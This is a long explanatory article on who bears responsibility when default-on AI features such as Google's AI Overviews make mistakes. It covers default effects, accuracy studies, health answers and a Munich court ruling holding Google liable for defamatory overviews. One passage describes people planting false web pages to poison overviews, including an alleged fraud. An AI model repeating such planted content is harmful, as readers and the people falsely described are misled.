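# Who is responsible when AI features that users never asked for make mistakes

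## What makes an AI feature unrequested, and whom its errors can harm

A person asks Google how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and a generative AI model writes a paragraph that appears above the links. Google calls this an AI Overview. The person did not open a chatbot or ask for a summary, and may never scroll down to the web pages the model drew on. Google began showing AI Overviews to the general public in the United States in May 2024. Apple, Microsoft and Meta have also added generative AI to phones, office software and messaging apps that people already had. Adding a feature to a product that people already use or pay for is known as bundling.

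A hallucination is a false statement that a generative model presents as fact, often with no support in its sources. People who encounter one in a chatbot went looking for an AI answer, but people who encounter one in a search engine or on a phone's lock screen often did not. Whether the company therefore bears more of the blame in the second case depends on what "never asked for" means and on who is harmed.

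### Four meanings of "never asked for"

In the plainest sense, an AI feature is unrequested if the user did not switch it on. A default-on feature is active unless the user switches it off, while an opt-in feature stays inactive until the user switches it on. The same tool can move from one category to the other. Google first tested AI Overviews in Search Labs, an experimental programme that users had to join, according to its answers in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews FAQs Including Why You Can't Disable AI Overviews*. It later showed them to everybody.

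A user can also leave a feature on without having requested a particular output. Google decides when to show an AI overview. According to its help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, one appears when the company's systems "determine that generative AI can be especially helpful". Google can fairly reply that the searcher asked a question and the overview answers it, much as its knowledge panels (boxes of facts beside the results) have done for years. A phone maker can't make that argument when its software condenses an incoming news alert, because the phone's owner didn't ask anything.

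There are also features that users cannot switch off. Google says AI Overviews is one of them. Its "Web" filter shows only text links, but users have to select it after running a search. The lack of an off switch became a public dispute in autumn 2026. In September, the school districts of New York and Los Angeles announced one-year moratoriums on students' use of generative AI. In early November, Google said it would turn off its Gemini chatbot and its search tools by default in schools and let administrators choose which to turn on. But schools that ban AI would also lose Google Search. Chris Phillips, a Google vice president, told The New York Times that "Search and AI are deeply integrated."

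Los Angeles removed AI Overviews from student devices anyway, probably with a third-party tool, according to *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey, 2026). Fairfax County in Virginia developed plug-ins to do the same. These workarounds suggest that "cannot" describes the settings Google chooses to offer more than any technical limit. Hundreds of Google employees signed a petition asking the company to let schools turn off the AI and keep the search. Pushback from district leaders and policymakers was still growing on 1 December, according to *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026).

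Tracy Pizzo, who left Google in 2022 after more than a decade there, suggested in NPR's *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (2026) that the company may have a legal motive for not giving schools an off switch for AI Overviews. Online publishers had sued Google under antitrust law, and their case depended on AI Overviews being a separate product from Search. By Pizzo's account, the judge held that the two form one integrated product and dismissed the suits. An off switch for schools would be evidence that they can be separated. The antitrust experts NPR consulted were not entirely convinced but did not dismiss the idea, and Google did not answer NPR's questions about it. Whatever Google's motive, whether the two are one product or separate ones affects what counts as unrequested. A person who searches has asked for the AI summary if it is part of Search, but if it is a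 separate product, they were never asked whether they wanted it.

Customers have a different grievance when a software maker adds an AI assistant to a subscription and raises the price. They pay for the assistant even if they never open it, and may still be paying for it after switching it off.

The table shows how these four meanings apply to five well-known features for individual users. In a workplace or school, an administrator often controls the settings, and companies change them frequently.

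| Feature | Did the user switch it on? | Did the user request the output? | Can the user switch it off? | Does the user pay through a bundle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews in Google Search | No | No; Google's systems decide when one appears | No; only a filter, search by search | No charge |
| Apple's notification summaries | Yes at launch in 2024; default-on from early 2025 | No | Yes | No separate charge; part of the phone |
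| Gemini in Gmail | No in most places; yes where the settings start off | Sometimes; drafts on request, some summaries unprompted | Yes | In paid Workspace plans |
| Copilot in Microsoft 365 | No | Usually, by typing a prompt | Yes, in the apps' settings | Yes |
| Meta AI in WhatsApp | No | Yes, by typing to it | No off switch for the button at its European launch in 2025 | No charge |

Google says Gmail's "smart features" are off by default in the European Economic Area, Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, which implies that they are on by default elsewhere.

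The five features draw the same complaint but work differently. WhatsApp users could not remove the Meta AI button, but it produces nothing until somebody types to it. iPhone owners can turn off notification summaries in a few taps, but until they do, the summaries appear without being requested. An unused button can't misinform anyone, so when a false statement does harm, whether anyone requested the output seems more relevant than whether the feature could be turned off.

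### Why defaults matter

Research on defaults gives some reason to doubt that many people who dislike a default-on feature will switch it off, though a company can answer that they are free to do so.

The classic study concerns organ donation. In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be donors. They told one group to imagine having just moved to a state where people were not donors unless they signed up, and a second group to imagine having just moved to one where everyone was a donor unless they declined. The rest had to choose with no default. Under the opt-in rule 42% agreed to donate, under the opt-out rule 82%, and with no default 79%. Participants could change their status with a mouse click, so physical effort explains very little of the gap.

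Johnson and Goldstein then compared consent rates across European countries. Among countries with an opt-in rule, the highest was 27.5%, in the Netherlands, even after a mailing of more than 12 million letters asking citizens to register. Among those with an opt-out rule, the lowest was 85.9%, in Sweden.

That second comparison is famous and easy to misread. Collins, in *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?*, criticizes the confused story around it and quotes the psychologist Dan Ariely describing the percentages as people "willing to donate their organs". In the opt-out countries, the percentages actually count everyone who has not refused, including people who have never thought about it. Actual donations differed far less. After adjusting for religion, education and transplant infrastructure, Johnson and Goldstein estimated that an opt-out rule raised the number of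 donors by about 16%, from 14.1 to 16.4 per million people. A later review, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), treats the consent rule as one factor among many. The same caution applies when a company counts the "users" of a default-on AI feature, because the count includes people who merely left it on.

The best single source on defaults in general is *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis that pools 58 datasets with 73,675 participants in all. Each dataset compares an opt-in with an opt-out version of the same choice. On average, the opt-out version raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect by the usual convention. In yes-or-no choices, that came to about 27 percentage points. The results varied, with 46 clearly positive, ten statistically indistinguishable from zero and two in the opposite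 direction. Effects were larger in consumer decisions, the category closest to software settings. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) also notes that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects than the early studies did. So defaults usually matter, but we can't safely put a number on the effect for a given AI feature without measuring it.

Why people stay with a default is a separate dispute, and it affects what can be inferred from their silence. One explanation is inertia, since changing a setting, or even thinking about it, takes effort. Another is that people take the default as an implied recommendation from whoever set it, and there is evidence that it influences them less when they distrust that party. A related idea is that people treat the preselected option as something they already have, so changing it feels like a loss. They may also want the default option and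 would have chosen it anyway.

Jachimowicz and colleagues tried to separate some of these. Two trained raters scored each study on how strongly its design made the default seem recommended, seem like the status quo, or easier to keep than to change. Defaults had larger effects where they seemed recommended or like the status quo, but ease made no detectable difference. That is weak evidence against inertia, because the scores were rough and few of the studies had varied the effort of opting out. That effort does vary in real systems. Chile, for example, once went from letting people refuse organ donation by ticking a box to requiring a notarised statement.

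The argument that people who keep a default really prefer it rests on the group in the 2003 experiment that had no default. In that group 79% agreed, very close to the 82% in the opt-out group, so the opt-in rule held people back from what most of them chose when they had to choose. A software company could say the same of its AI summaries, and it might be right. To show this, it would have to ask users directly, with neither answer preselected, and publish the result.

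If users leave a feature on out of inertia, their silence is almost no evidence of consent. If they leave it on because they take the default as a recommendation, the company has in effect vouched for the tool and would find it awkward to tell them they should not have relied on it. The company's position is strongest if users actually prefer the feature, though wanting summaries doesn't mean accepting false ones. The research applies only loosely to AI Overviews because it deals with people who could have opted out.

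### Reader, person described and source

So far the user has been the only person in view. Three different groups can suffer when an AI feature gets something wrong.

The reader is the person who sees the output and may act on it, for example by taking the wrong dose or missing a deadline. The four meanings of "never asked for" apply directly only to readers. Readers are also the group that has some kind of agreement with the company, through its terms of use, and that sees the disclaimer that the output may be wrong and should be checked. Google's disclaimer is "AI responses may include mistakes."

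The person described is whoever the output makes claims about, which can be a company as well as an individual. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, give the example of Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler whom Google's AI summary falsely identified as a sex offender, and who has sued in Ontario. The claim would be just as false and damaging if everyone who saw it had opted in to AI Overviews. Turning a feature on by default does change the size of the audience, because a false statement in a tool that few people switch on reaches few people.

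The source is the publisher whose work the model summarises or whose name appears on the output. A source can lose visitors when people read the summary without visiting its site, and it can lose credibility when a false statement circulates under its name. Sources, too, have been included in AI features by default. *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google was only rolling out a way for websites to opt out of its AI search features in the summer of 2026, more than two years after the public launch.

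Neither the person described nor the source accepted terms of use for the output. A contract ordinarily binds only its parties, so a reader's agreement to double-check everything does not limit MacIsaac's claim. A disclaimer might still matter indirectly if it leads readers to disbelieve what they read, but their acceptance of the terms does not show that it did.

### Five legal routes

Most claims over a faulty AI feature take one of five routes, and the missing request carries a different weight in each.

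Defamation law mainly protects the person or company whose reputation a false statement damages. In the United States, such a claim has to overcome Section 230, which stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Schneier and Sanders argue that AI Overviews are more like a publisher than a phone company, because the model rewrites other people's words instead of merely carrying them. Their reasoning would apply whether or not the reader asked for the summary.

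In negligence, the claimant must show that the company owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused the loss. Schneier and Sanders see a possible precedent in Air Canada, which was held liable for a discount that its chatbot wrongly promised. The airline had argued that the bot was a "separate legal entity". The passenger had asked the chatbot a question, so a company can be liable for an answer that somebody requested.

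Product liability covers injuries caused by defective products, in some cases without proof that the maker was careless (strict liability). Injured readers can sue under it if a court accepts an AI answer as a product.

Consumer law forbids misleading and unfair commercial practices, and regulators can often enforce it without waiting for an injured customer to sue. It is most relevant to bundled AI features, because the complaint may be about the price or how the company presented the choice, even if the AI never made an error.

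Data protection law, which controls what companies may do with personal information, is the legal route where the default setting matters most. For users in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland, Google cites consent as its legal basis for using Gmail content to provide smart features, and it leaves those features off until the user turns them on. European law also requires personal data to be accurate, so a person described inaccurately may have a second claim.

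Sources don't fit well into any of the five. A publisher whose name appears on a false alert may have a complaint about harm to its reputation, but a publisher that loses visitors to an accurate summary has not been defamed or injured by a defective product. This helps explain why the publishers who sued Google over lost business used antitrust law.

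## How often Google's AI Overviews are wrong, and how much error is acceptable

Most of these legal claims start with a false statement, and Google's AI Overviews have produced some well-known ones. Outsiders can't inspect the system, but Google has described its main parts, and researchers have tested it with tens of thousands of searches.

### How Google produces an overview

Google uses software to decide which searches get an overview. The company says it needs "high confidence in the quality of the responses" and holds back on dangerous or fast-changing topics, but it doesn't publish the criteria. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and got an overview for 13.7% of them. Searches phrased as questions produced an overview 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for other searches. Health searches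 produced one 26.6% of the time and political searches 7.5%, so Google may be more cautious about politics than about medicine.

Trending searches are mostly about sport and entertainment, which keeps the overall share low. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recorded the searches that paid volunteers in the United States made in January and February 2026, and about 42% of those searches triggered an overview.

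When a search triggers an overview, the software gathers material, including web pages found with the help of Google's search ranking and entries from the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things. A customised version of Gemini, Google's large language model, then writes a summary. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, is meant to make the model rely more on the retrieved documents and less on its training. The same search can produce a different answer a few seconds later.

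Google also attaches links to pages that should back up the claims. The median overview in Xu and colleagues' sample had eight links. About 30% of the linked sites didn't appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search. Gemini may also have written the summary partly from its training, with the system finding plausible links afterwards. Webb (2026), in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, concedes that outsiders can't know exactly what text Gemini receives.

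### Where the errors come from

Some errors occur because AI Overviews draw on unreliable pages. Soon after the US launch in May 2024, overviews advised people to put glue on pizza and to eat rocks. Domus' *How's Google's AI-powered search, Overviews, performing?* (2024) traces the glue advice to a joking thread on Reddit, a discussion site that Google often ranks highly. Those answers came from an early version, and Google has since replaced the underlying model more than once.

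People can still plant false pages on purpose. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post about a hot-dog-eating championship that never took place and ranked himself first. A day later, Google's AI named him as the leading hot-dog eater among technology journalists. A Google spokesperson called most such examples "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do." That description fits the hot-dog search, but people do look up strangers' names. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) reports that, according to the FBI, an Oregon man used manipulated overviews to pass himself off as an American football player, in an alleged fraud that cost dozens of women $1.3 million.

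In other cases the system finds a good page and the model misreads it. One early overview repeated the myth that Barack Obama is a Muslim, based on an academic paper that debunked it. The paper's title was a question, which the model in effect took as a statement. In a later test, someone asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame. The overview said there was no record of his induction, but linked to the organisation's own list of inductees, which included him. If a search returns pages about two people or two companies with the same name, the model may also treat them as one and attribute one's record to the other.

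Some AI Overviews also make claims that none of their links confirm. When asked when Bob Marley's home became a museum, Google answered 1987, but the museum opened on 11 May 1986. One of the three links led to a Facebook post with no opening date, another to a travel blog that was vague about the date, and the third to a Wikipedia page that gave both years. A reader who opened all three might still not have known which year was right.

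### The study behind the 91% figure

The most widely quoted accuracy figure for AI Overviews is 91%. It comes from Oumi, an AI start-up that tested them at the request of The New York Times. The Star reprinted the newspaper's report as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). Oumi tested Google with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions with known answers that OpenAI built for testing language models. The overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025, when Gemini 2 handled the hardest searches, and 91% in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3.

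Oumi had another AI model, GPT-5, check only whether each overview matched the known answer to the question. An overview that gave the correct date and then added a false detail still counted as correct.

Oumi also tested whether the links backed up the text, using its own claim-checking model. It could do this only where it managed to recover both the overview and the exact passages that Google had linked. Webb, writing for the company, gives results for 1,609 overviews from Gemini 3:

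| Result | Share of overviews |
|---|---|
| Correct, and the links supported every claim | 39% |
| Correct, but the links left at least one claim unsupported | 52% |
| Incorrect | 9% |

The overviews seem to have become less well supported as they became more accurate. Oumi had usable overviews from both models for 158 of the questions. On these, accuracy rose from 89% to 94%, while the share of overviews that were correct but not fully supported rose from 37% to 56%. Oumi's chart shows the 37% and 56% as shares of all 158 overviews, although the Times described them as shares of the correct answers. As shares of the correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%.

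An unsupported claim may be true, but the reader can't tell whether it is. "Even when the answer is true, how can you know it is true?" asked Manos Koukoumidis, Oumi's chief executive.

Google said the study had "serious holes". It objected that SimpleQA itself contains wrong answers and that its questions are not what people search for. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's own corrected version of it differ by about three percentage points. That largely answers the first objection but not the second, because SimpleQA consists of difficult trivia. Google may do better on everyday questions, which are often easier, or worse on medical and legal ones, where a correct sentence can mislead because of what it omits. The 91% is a reasonable estimate for hard factual questions with short answers, but there is no good way to convert it into a rate for all searches.

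The support figures need more caution than the accuracy figure. Oumi sells tools for building models like its claim checker, so it has an interest in the result. One of the hand checks that Webb describes covered only 25 overviews. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) used the public version of the same checker and found it stricter than human coders, accepting 54% of a sample of 100 statements as supported when the coders accepted 67%.

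The Times also reported that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. But this assumes that every search produces an overview. If 42% of searches produce one, the figure would be about 22 million an hour, and if 13.7% do, it would be about 7 million. All three figures also assume that Google gets ordinary questions wrong as often as hard trivia. The number is certainly large, but nobody outside Google knows it to within a factor of several.

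Xu and colleagues used more ordinary searches and got a more favourable result. They split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and had a model compare each claim with the linked pages. The model judged 11.0% of the claims unsupported. The linked pages didn't mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with each other on 1.4%. For example, one overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, but the linked pages described a loop around it without entering orbit.

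The 11% may be too high. The researchers didn't check the linked social media and video pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also changed between the search and the check. But this method tests only whether an overview matches its links. If a page is wrong and the overview repeats the mistake, the claim still counts as supported.

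### Health answers

In January 2026 the Guardian published an investigation into overviews on medical questions. In one example, a search for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests", the overview listed many numbers with little context and didn't account for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust, a charity, pointed out that people can have normal results and still have serious liver disease, which the overview didn't mention. A patient whose results fell within the range might skip a follow-up appointment.

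After the investigation Google removed the overviews for that search and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests". Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that neither search still produced one. But an overview appeared when the Guardian typed "lft reference range", an abbreviated form of the same question. According to the Irish Examiner's *Google removes some AI summaries after users’ health put at risk*, which carried the Guardian's follow-up, Google said it was reviewing the new examples and didn't comment on individual removals.

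Google left up other overviews that the Guardian had reported, including some on cancer and mental health that experts called "completely wrong" and "really dangerous". It said they linked to well-known, reputable sources and told people when to seek expert advice. Gregory's later Guardian article, *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, disputes the second claim, reporting that the company plays down its warnings that the medical advice may be wrong.

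The investigation showed that dangerous answers existed and that Google could remove them when a newspaper asked. It couldn't show how common such answers were, because the journalists chose the examples. The follow-up names no patient who was harmed, so it doesn't show whether an injured reader could get compensation under product liability law.

The best source for an error rate is the audit by Agnoli and colleagues. Between 16 and 18 September 2026, they sent Google 3,611 health questions from HealthBench, a test that OpenAI built for medical chatbots. Google showed an overview for 96.4% of them. Physicians had written criteria for what a good answer to each question should contain and sometimes what it must leave out. GPT-4.1, an AI model, marked the overviews against these criteria.

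In their criteria, the physicians listed specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid for 2,065 of the overviews, and 22.2% of these overviews made at least one such claim. One error they anticipated was recommending a blood test every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The 22.2% figure covers only questions where a physician anticipated a specific error, so it isn't the share of all health overviews that are dangerous. Google did much better on emergencies, where 94.9% of overviews on 413 questions correctly sent the person to a doctor or hospital with appropriate urgency. Most of the accuracy marks that overviews lost were for omissions rather than false statements.

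The questions averaged 44 words, far longer than a typical search, but the main results held when the researchers looked only at the shorter questions.

The researchers' findings on links weaken Google's defence. After correcting for the strictness of the checker, they estimated that the linked pages supported about 57% of the statements that carried a link, with a plausible range from 45% to 69%. For example, one overview told a parent who asked about a child's bumped head to keep the child awake, but none of the linked pages contained that advice. Overviews with well-supported statements were no more accurate than the rest, and overviews with no links scored about the same, so readers can infer very little from the presence of links about whether the medical advice is right. Overviews on high-risk questions were also the most likely to have no links (17.6%, compared with 6.4% on low-risk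 questions).

Xu and colleagues found that health was one of the best categories, with almost 95% of claims supported. Their sample contained only 74 health overviews, all from trending searches, and they used a different checker. Short, popular questions are probably easier to answer from a web page than a patient's detailed account of symptoms, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure that this explains their different results.

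### How rarely readers click through

Google advises people to double-check its AI responses. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* suggests that few people open the sources to do so. In March 2025, 900 US adults let Pew track their browsing. Pew then reran their 68,879 searches, and 12,593 of them produced an AI summary. People clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits to those pages and an ordinary result on 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits.

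These figures don't prove that summaries cause people to click less. Overviews appear more often on questions, and a person with a simple question may not need to read further anyway. The researchers also reran the searches in April, so some pages may have changed.

Agarwal and Sen ran an experiment to test whether overviews cause people to click through to outside websites less often. They had 1,065 people install a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension hid every overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. On searches that triggered an overview, people who could see it clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search, 38% less than the 0.61 times for people who couldn't. In a later summary for the website ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen put the drop at 39.8%. The two groups behaved alike on searches that triggered no overview, as expected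 if the overviews caused the drop. The whole effect came from overviews at the top of the page.

A reader who doesn't click hasn't necessarily been misled. Someone looking for a film's running time can read it and leave satisfied, which search engineers call good abandonment. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a test of a new ranking model in which clicks rose while predicted good abandonment fell, so clicks alone are a poor measure of whether a search worked. But if an overview is wrong, a reader who doesn't open another page has little chance of finding out. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and read that there were no credible reports of his death. He noticed the mistake because a newspaper headline about the death appeared just below. The value of source-checking as a defence also came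 up in the Munich case in which a court held Google liable for false overview answers (Bonk, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers*).

### How much error is acceptable

No single error rate is acceptable for every search. It depends on what a right answer is worth to the reader and what a wrong one costs. Let *b* be the value of a correct overview, *h* the cost of an error that the reader believes, and *p* the probability that the reader believes it. If *e* is the error rate, the average overview is worth

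(1 − *e*) × *b* − *e* × *p* × *h*

to the reader. Correct answers bring in the gain, and believed errors take away from it. A little rearranging shows that the feature does net good only when

*e* < *b* / (*b* + *ph*).

Every number in the following table is invented, to show how the limit moves.

| Invented case | *b* | *h* | *p* | *ph* | Error rate must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film trivia | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
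| Health question; the overview is very useful | 1 | 40 | 0.5 | 20 | 4.8% |
| Health question; the overview adds little to the links | 0.2 | 40 | 0.5 | 20 | 1.0% |
| The same, with a more trusting reader | 0.2 | 40 | 0.8 | 32 | 0.6% |

For film trivia, Google could be wrong almost half the time and still do more good than harm, although people would presumably stop believing it. For the health question, a system that was right 95% of the time would not quite be accurate enough, even in the more favourable case. At the 9% error rate in Oumi's February test, the answers do more good than harm only if *ph* is less than about ten times *b*. That condition seems easy to meet for the year a museum opened and hard to meet for a liver test.

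This is why an accuracy figure for the whole product is little help in deciding how much error is acceptable. Google's software already decides for each search whether to show an overview, so Google can show them for some searches and not others. Agnoli and colleagues urge it to switch overviews off, or refer people to a doctor, when a health question is too complex or risky, which in the formula means when *ph* is large.

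Showing overviews by default may lower *b*, because they also reach people who would have been happy with the links. For those people, *b* is only what the overview adds to the search results. When Agarwal and Sen surveyed their participants after two weeks, people without overviews were as satisfied as those with them with the quality of their results and how easily they found information. This is the best evidence for a low *b*, although such a survey could easily miss a few seconds saved on each search.

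Default-on delivery may also raise *p*. The overview sits at the top of a page that people have trusted for years, and some readers may not realise that a machine wrote it. People also often take a default as a recommendation. But there is less evidence for this effect, and it is mixed. Agarwal and Sen found some sign that overviews reduced clicks more among people who were comfortable with AI tools. These people are the most likely to opt in, and if they also check less, an opt-in feature could have the higher *p*. None of these studies measured belief directly.

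The strongest argument in Google's favour is that web pages also contain errors. The 1.0% limit in the table is right only if readers without an overview are never misled. Suppose instead that 5% of people who rely on the links come away with a false answer, that a correct answer is worth 1 however the reader gets it, that the overview saves time worth 0.2, and that *ph* is still 20 for either kind of error. The overview then does net good if its error rate is below about 6%, because the time it saves makes up for slightly more errors than in the pages it replaces. These numbers are invented as well, but the acceptable error rate does depend on how often search results mislead people, which critics leave out if they count only the errors in overviews.

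It is harder to say whether overviews are about as reliable as the pages they replace. Xu and colleagues scored the credibility of websites from 0 to 1. Sites linked in overviews averaged 0.73, against 0.61 for everything on the first page of results, partly because the ordinary results contained far more social media and video. But people mostly click near the top, and the first three results scored slightly higher than the overviews' links. For health questions, Agnoli and colleagues found that ordinary results did better than overviews on four of six measures of quality, though by small margins. Good sources also don't guarantee a good summary, as the Obama paper showed. No study has yet given people the same questions with and without overviews and then tested what they believe, though Google is well placed to run one.

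Even a favourable result would apply only to readers. The formula adds up gains and losses as if they fell on the same person, which is roughly true of someone who uses Google every day and is occasionally misled, but not of Ashley MacIsaac, the fiddler whom an overview falsely identified as a sex offender. Millions of correct answers to other people's questions did nothing to offset the damage to his reputation. Those answers may justify keeping the feature running, but not leaving MacIsaac to bear the harm from its mistakes.

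## The Munich judgment on AI Overviews

In January 2026, Google's AI Overviews linked two German publishers to scams, putting them in much the same position as MacIsaac. The publishers went to court, and on 28 May 2026 Munich Regional Court I ordered Google to stop making the claims. The judgment, available in German as LG München I (2026) and in English translation as Munich Regional Court I (2026), explains why Google is responsible for the text even though no person at Google wrote it.

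### From the first search to the judgment

The first claimant is a publishing house with 12 imprints and an online shop, Verlagshaus24. The second, GeraMond, belongs to it and publishes books and magazines on technology and history. On 20 January, a search for the shop's name together with *Betrugsmasche*, a German word for a scam, produced an overview that began with "Yes". According to the overview, the shop was known for dubious business practices. Customers supposedly took out subscriptions without realising it, paid for digital content that never arrived and got no reply to their letters, while the company kept changing its name. The overview also included advice not to pay unjustified demands and to be extremely cautious.

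Google didn't dispute that its autocomplete suggested *Betrugsmasche* ("scam") when someone typed the company's name. So a person who only wanted to order a magazine could have accepted the suggestion out of curiosity and received an AI Overview confirming it.

A second search on 26 January brought up a differently worded overview, which also described unexpected invoices for "Premium Gold packages" after phone calls. Both overviews linked to a law firm's article that warned about another business. The article didn't mention either publisher, so the software had apparently mixed up two companies.

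On 2 February the publishers' lawyers sent Google a warning letter, with a copy by email. They demanded that Google stop showing the text and sign an undertaking to pay a penalty if it showed it again. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that email address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February another search still returned a text with similar main points. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

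At some point Google's search began to produce overviews with a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious business. Google attributed the change to machine learning. The court heard the case on 23 April and gave judgment five weeks later.

### Why the overview counts as Google's own statement

German law lets a company demand that an infringer stop violating its rights, whether or not the infringer was careless. A direct infringer commits the violation itself, while an indirect infringer contributes to someone else's. Courts have normally treated search engines as indirect infringers because the pages they list are written by other people. Search engines are therefore covered by notice and takedown, a rule that makes an intermediary liable only if it fails to act after someone tells it about unlawful content.

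The test comes from a 2018 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest court for civil cases. A search engine that only helps people find pages is an indirect infringer, but one that adopts the content as its own is a direct infringer. It adopts the content if a reasonable average user, considering everything on display, would think the search engine had taken responsibility for that content. The Federal Court added that judges should be cautious about concluding this.

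The Munich court reached that conclusion anyway, starting with the overview's wording. Unlike a list of links, the overview answered the search with "Yes". It then sorted its material under headings and added advice, in an arrangement that none of the linked pages had.

The court emphasized "above all" that the overview made claims that appeared in none of the search results. No linked page connected the publishers with the other business or reported that they kept switching between names. The judges thought that if Google had shown only search results, the law firm's article would hardly have come up, and certainly not as the first source.

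The court also relied on Google's control of the AI. Google had introduced it and offered it to users, and only Google could influence its algorithms. That control answers the objection that nobody at the company chose the words. The court never asked whether anybody had, because a direct infringer can be liable without being at fault.

These reasons fit a hallucination well, but the judgment also covers claims that may have come from customer reviews, such as those about ignored letters and undelivered content. The court held Google responsible for these because the overview had reworded the reviews rather than quoting them. Nearly every overview rewords its sources, so on this reading Google could be liable for a false accusation that its software paraphrased accurately. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) describes "a relatively low threshold" for treating such text as the provider's own,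 at least where it adds new content and advice.

Freedom of expression did not protect Google either. The court classed some of the claims, including "known for dubious business practices", as opinions, which the German constitution protects even when they are harsh or unreasonable. But the opinion about dubious practices rested largely on the false connection with the other business. The judges also observed that an algorithm's output doesn't express anyone's conviction. They regarded the overview mainly as a commercial service, so they gave freedom of expression less weight.

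### Search results and autocomplete

Google relied on the Federal Court's 2018 reasons for treating search engines leniently. The court had said that people could not make sensible use of the internet without search engines, and that a general duty to check pages in advance would threaten the engines' existence. A search engine usually has no contact with the people who write the pages and can't investigate the facts. It therefore only has to act after receiving specific notice of a violation that is clear at first glance.

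The Munich court thought that neither reason applied to AI Overviews. Google can check an overview without contacting anyone, by comparing it with the pages it draws on. The court also considered overviews "by no means essential for using the internet", since the links already make the mass of data manageable. An overview weighs and arranges that data by a method the user can't see. The judges accepted that many people may find overviews helpful, but didn't think this justified the same exemption.

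Comparing an overview with its sources is technically realistic, since Xu and colleagues automated something similar. Such a comparison could have caught the invented connection between the publishers and the other business, but not a falsehood copied from a web page. The argument about checking is therefore much stronger for the claims without a source than for the reworded reviews.

The 2013 ruling on autocomplete was harder to distinguish, because it normally required notice even for Google's own content. The Federal Court had held that Google was in principle responsible for its search suggestions, which counted as its own content because its program worked out which words to combine. But the court limited Google's liability to what the company could reasonably prevent, which normally meant that Google had to know about the problem first.

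The Munich judges replied that autocomplete suggests a question, whereas an overview formulates an answer. The distinction has some merit, because suggesting the word "scam" after a company's name only hints at an accusation, while an overview that answers "Yes" makes it. This explains why an overview can do more damage, but it is less convincing as a reason to hold Google liable before anyone complains.

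The court said "it may be worth considering" a duty to check that begins only with a complaint. It didn't have to settle that point, because the publishers had complained by email and through Google's own form, and Google still hadn't compared the overview with its sources. The judges rejected the further condition that the violation must be obvious. They also said that Google can't rely on notice and takedown. Even so, a company that promptly removed a false overview after the first complaint would have a better case than Google had.

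### Readers who could have checked the links

Parts of the overview had link icons that opened the relevant search results. Google argued that reasonable users could tell from these icons that the summary was based on other people's pages. Its lawyers said at the hearing that these users also knew they should not trust AI-generated information blindly.

The court accepted that this might be true of users but did not think it excused Google. The overview went beyond the linked pages, so it didn't simply repeat what others had written. And someone who makes a false statement is generally liable for it even if further research would expose the error. German courts already apply this to newspaper front pages. Because some people read only the headline, the newspaper is responsible for what it says if it makes a complete statement. The judges treated the overview the same way because it was understandable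 by itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable. They added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if people had to check every link.

The court cited no research on what readers do, but Pew's finding that people rarely click a summary's links supports its comparison.

The judgment is less clear about disclaimers. Google labelled the text as an AI overview and put further explanation behind a three-dot menu, but the court evidently didn't regard either as a warning. A prominent notice might have weakened the finding that readers had no reason to check, but it would not have answered the court's more general point that the chance to discover a falsehood doesn't excuse the person who spreads it.

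### Host immunity and the lack of another defendant

The publishers would have had trouble holding anyone but Google responsible, since they could hardly sue the law firm over an article that never mentioned them. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, victims would have no effective remedy against false claims that took some investigation to disprove. This was one reason the judges did not extend the search-engine rules to AI Overviews.

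Google's defence illustrates the problem. Google said the violation was not obvious because it could not know whether the publishers were connected with the other business. The argument that victims would otherwise have no remedy is weaker when an overview repeats an accusation that a website actually made. The victim can then sue the website, although winning that case may not remove the overview.

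Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act provides a separate protection for hosts, meaning services that store information supplied by their users. A host isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it acts quickly once it finds out. The court held that Google could not use this protection because it was not merely acting as a host.

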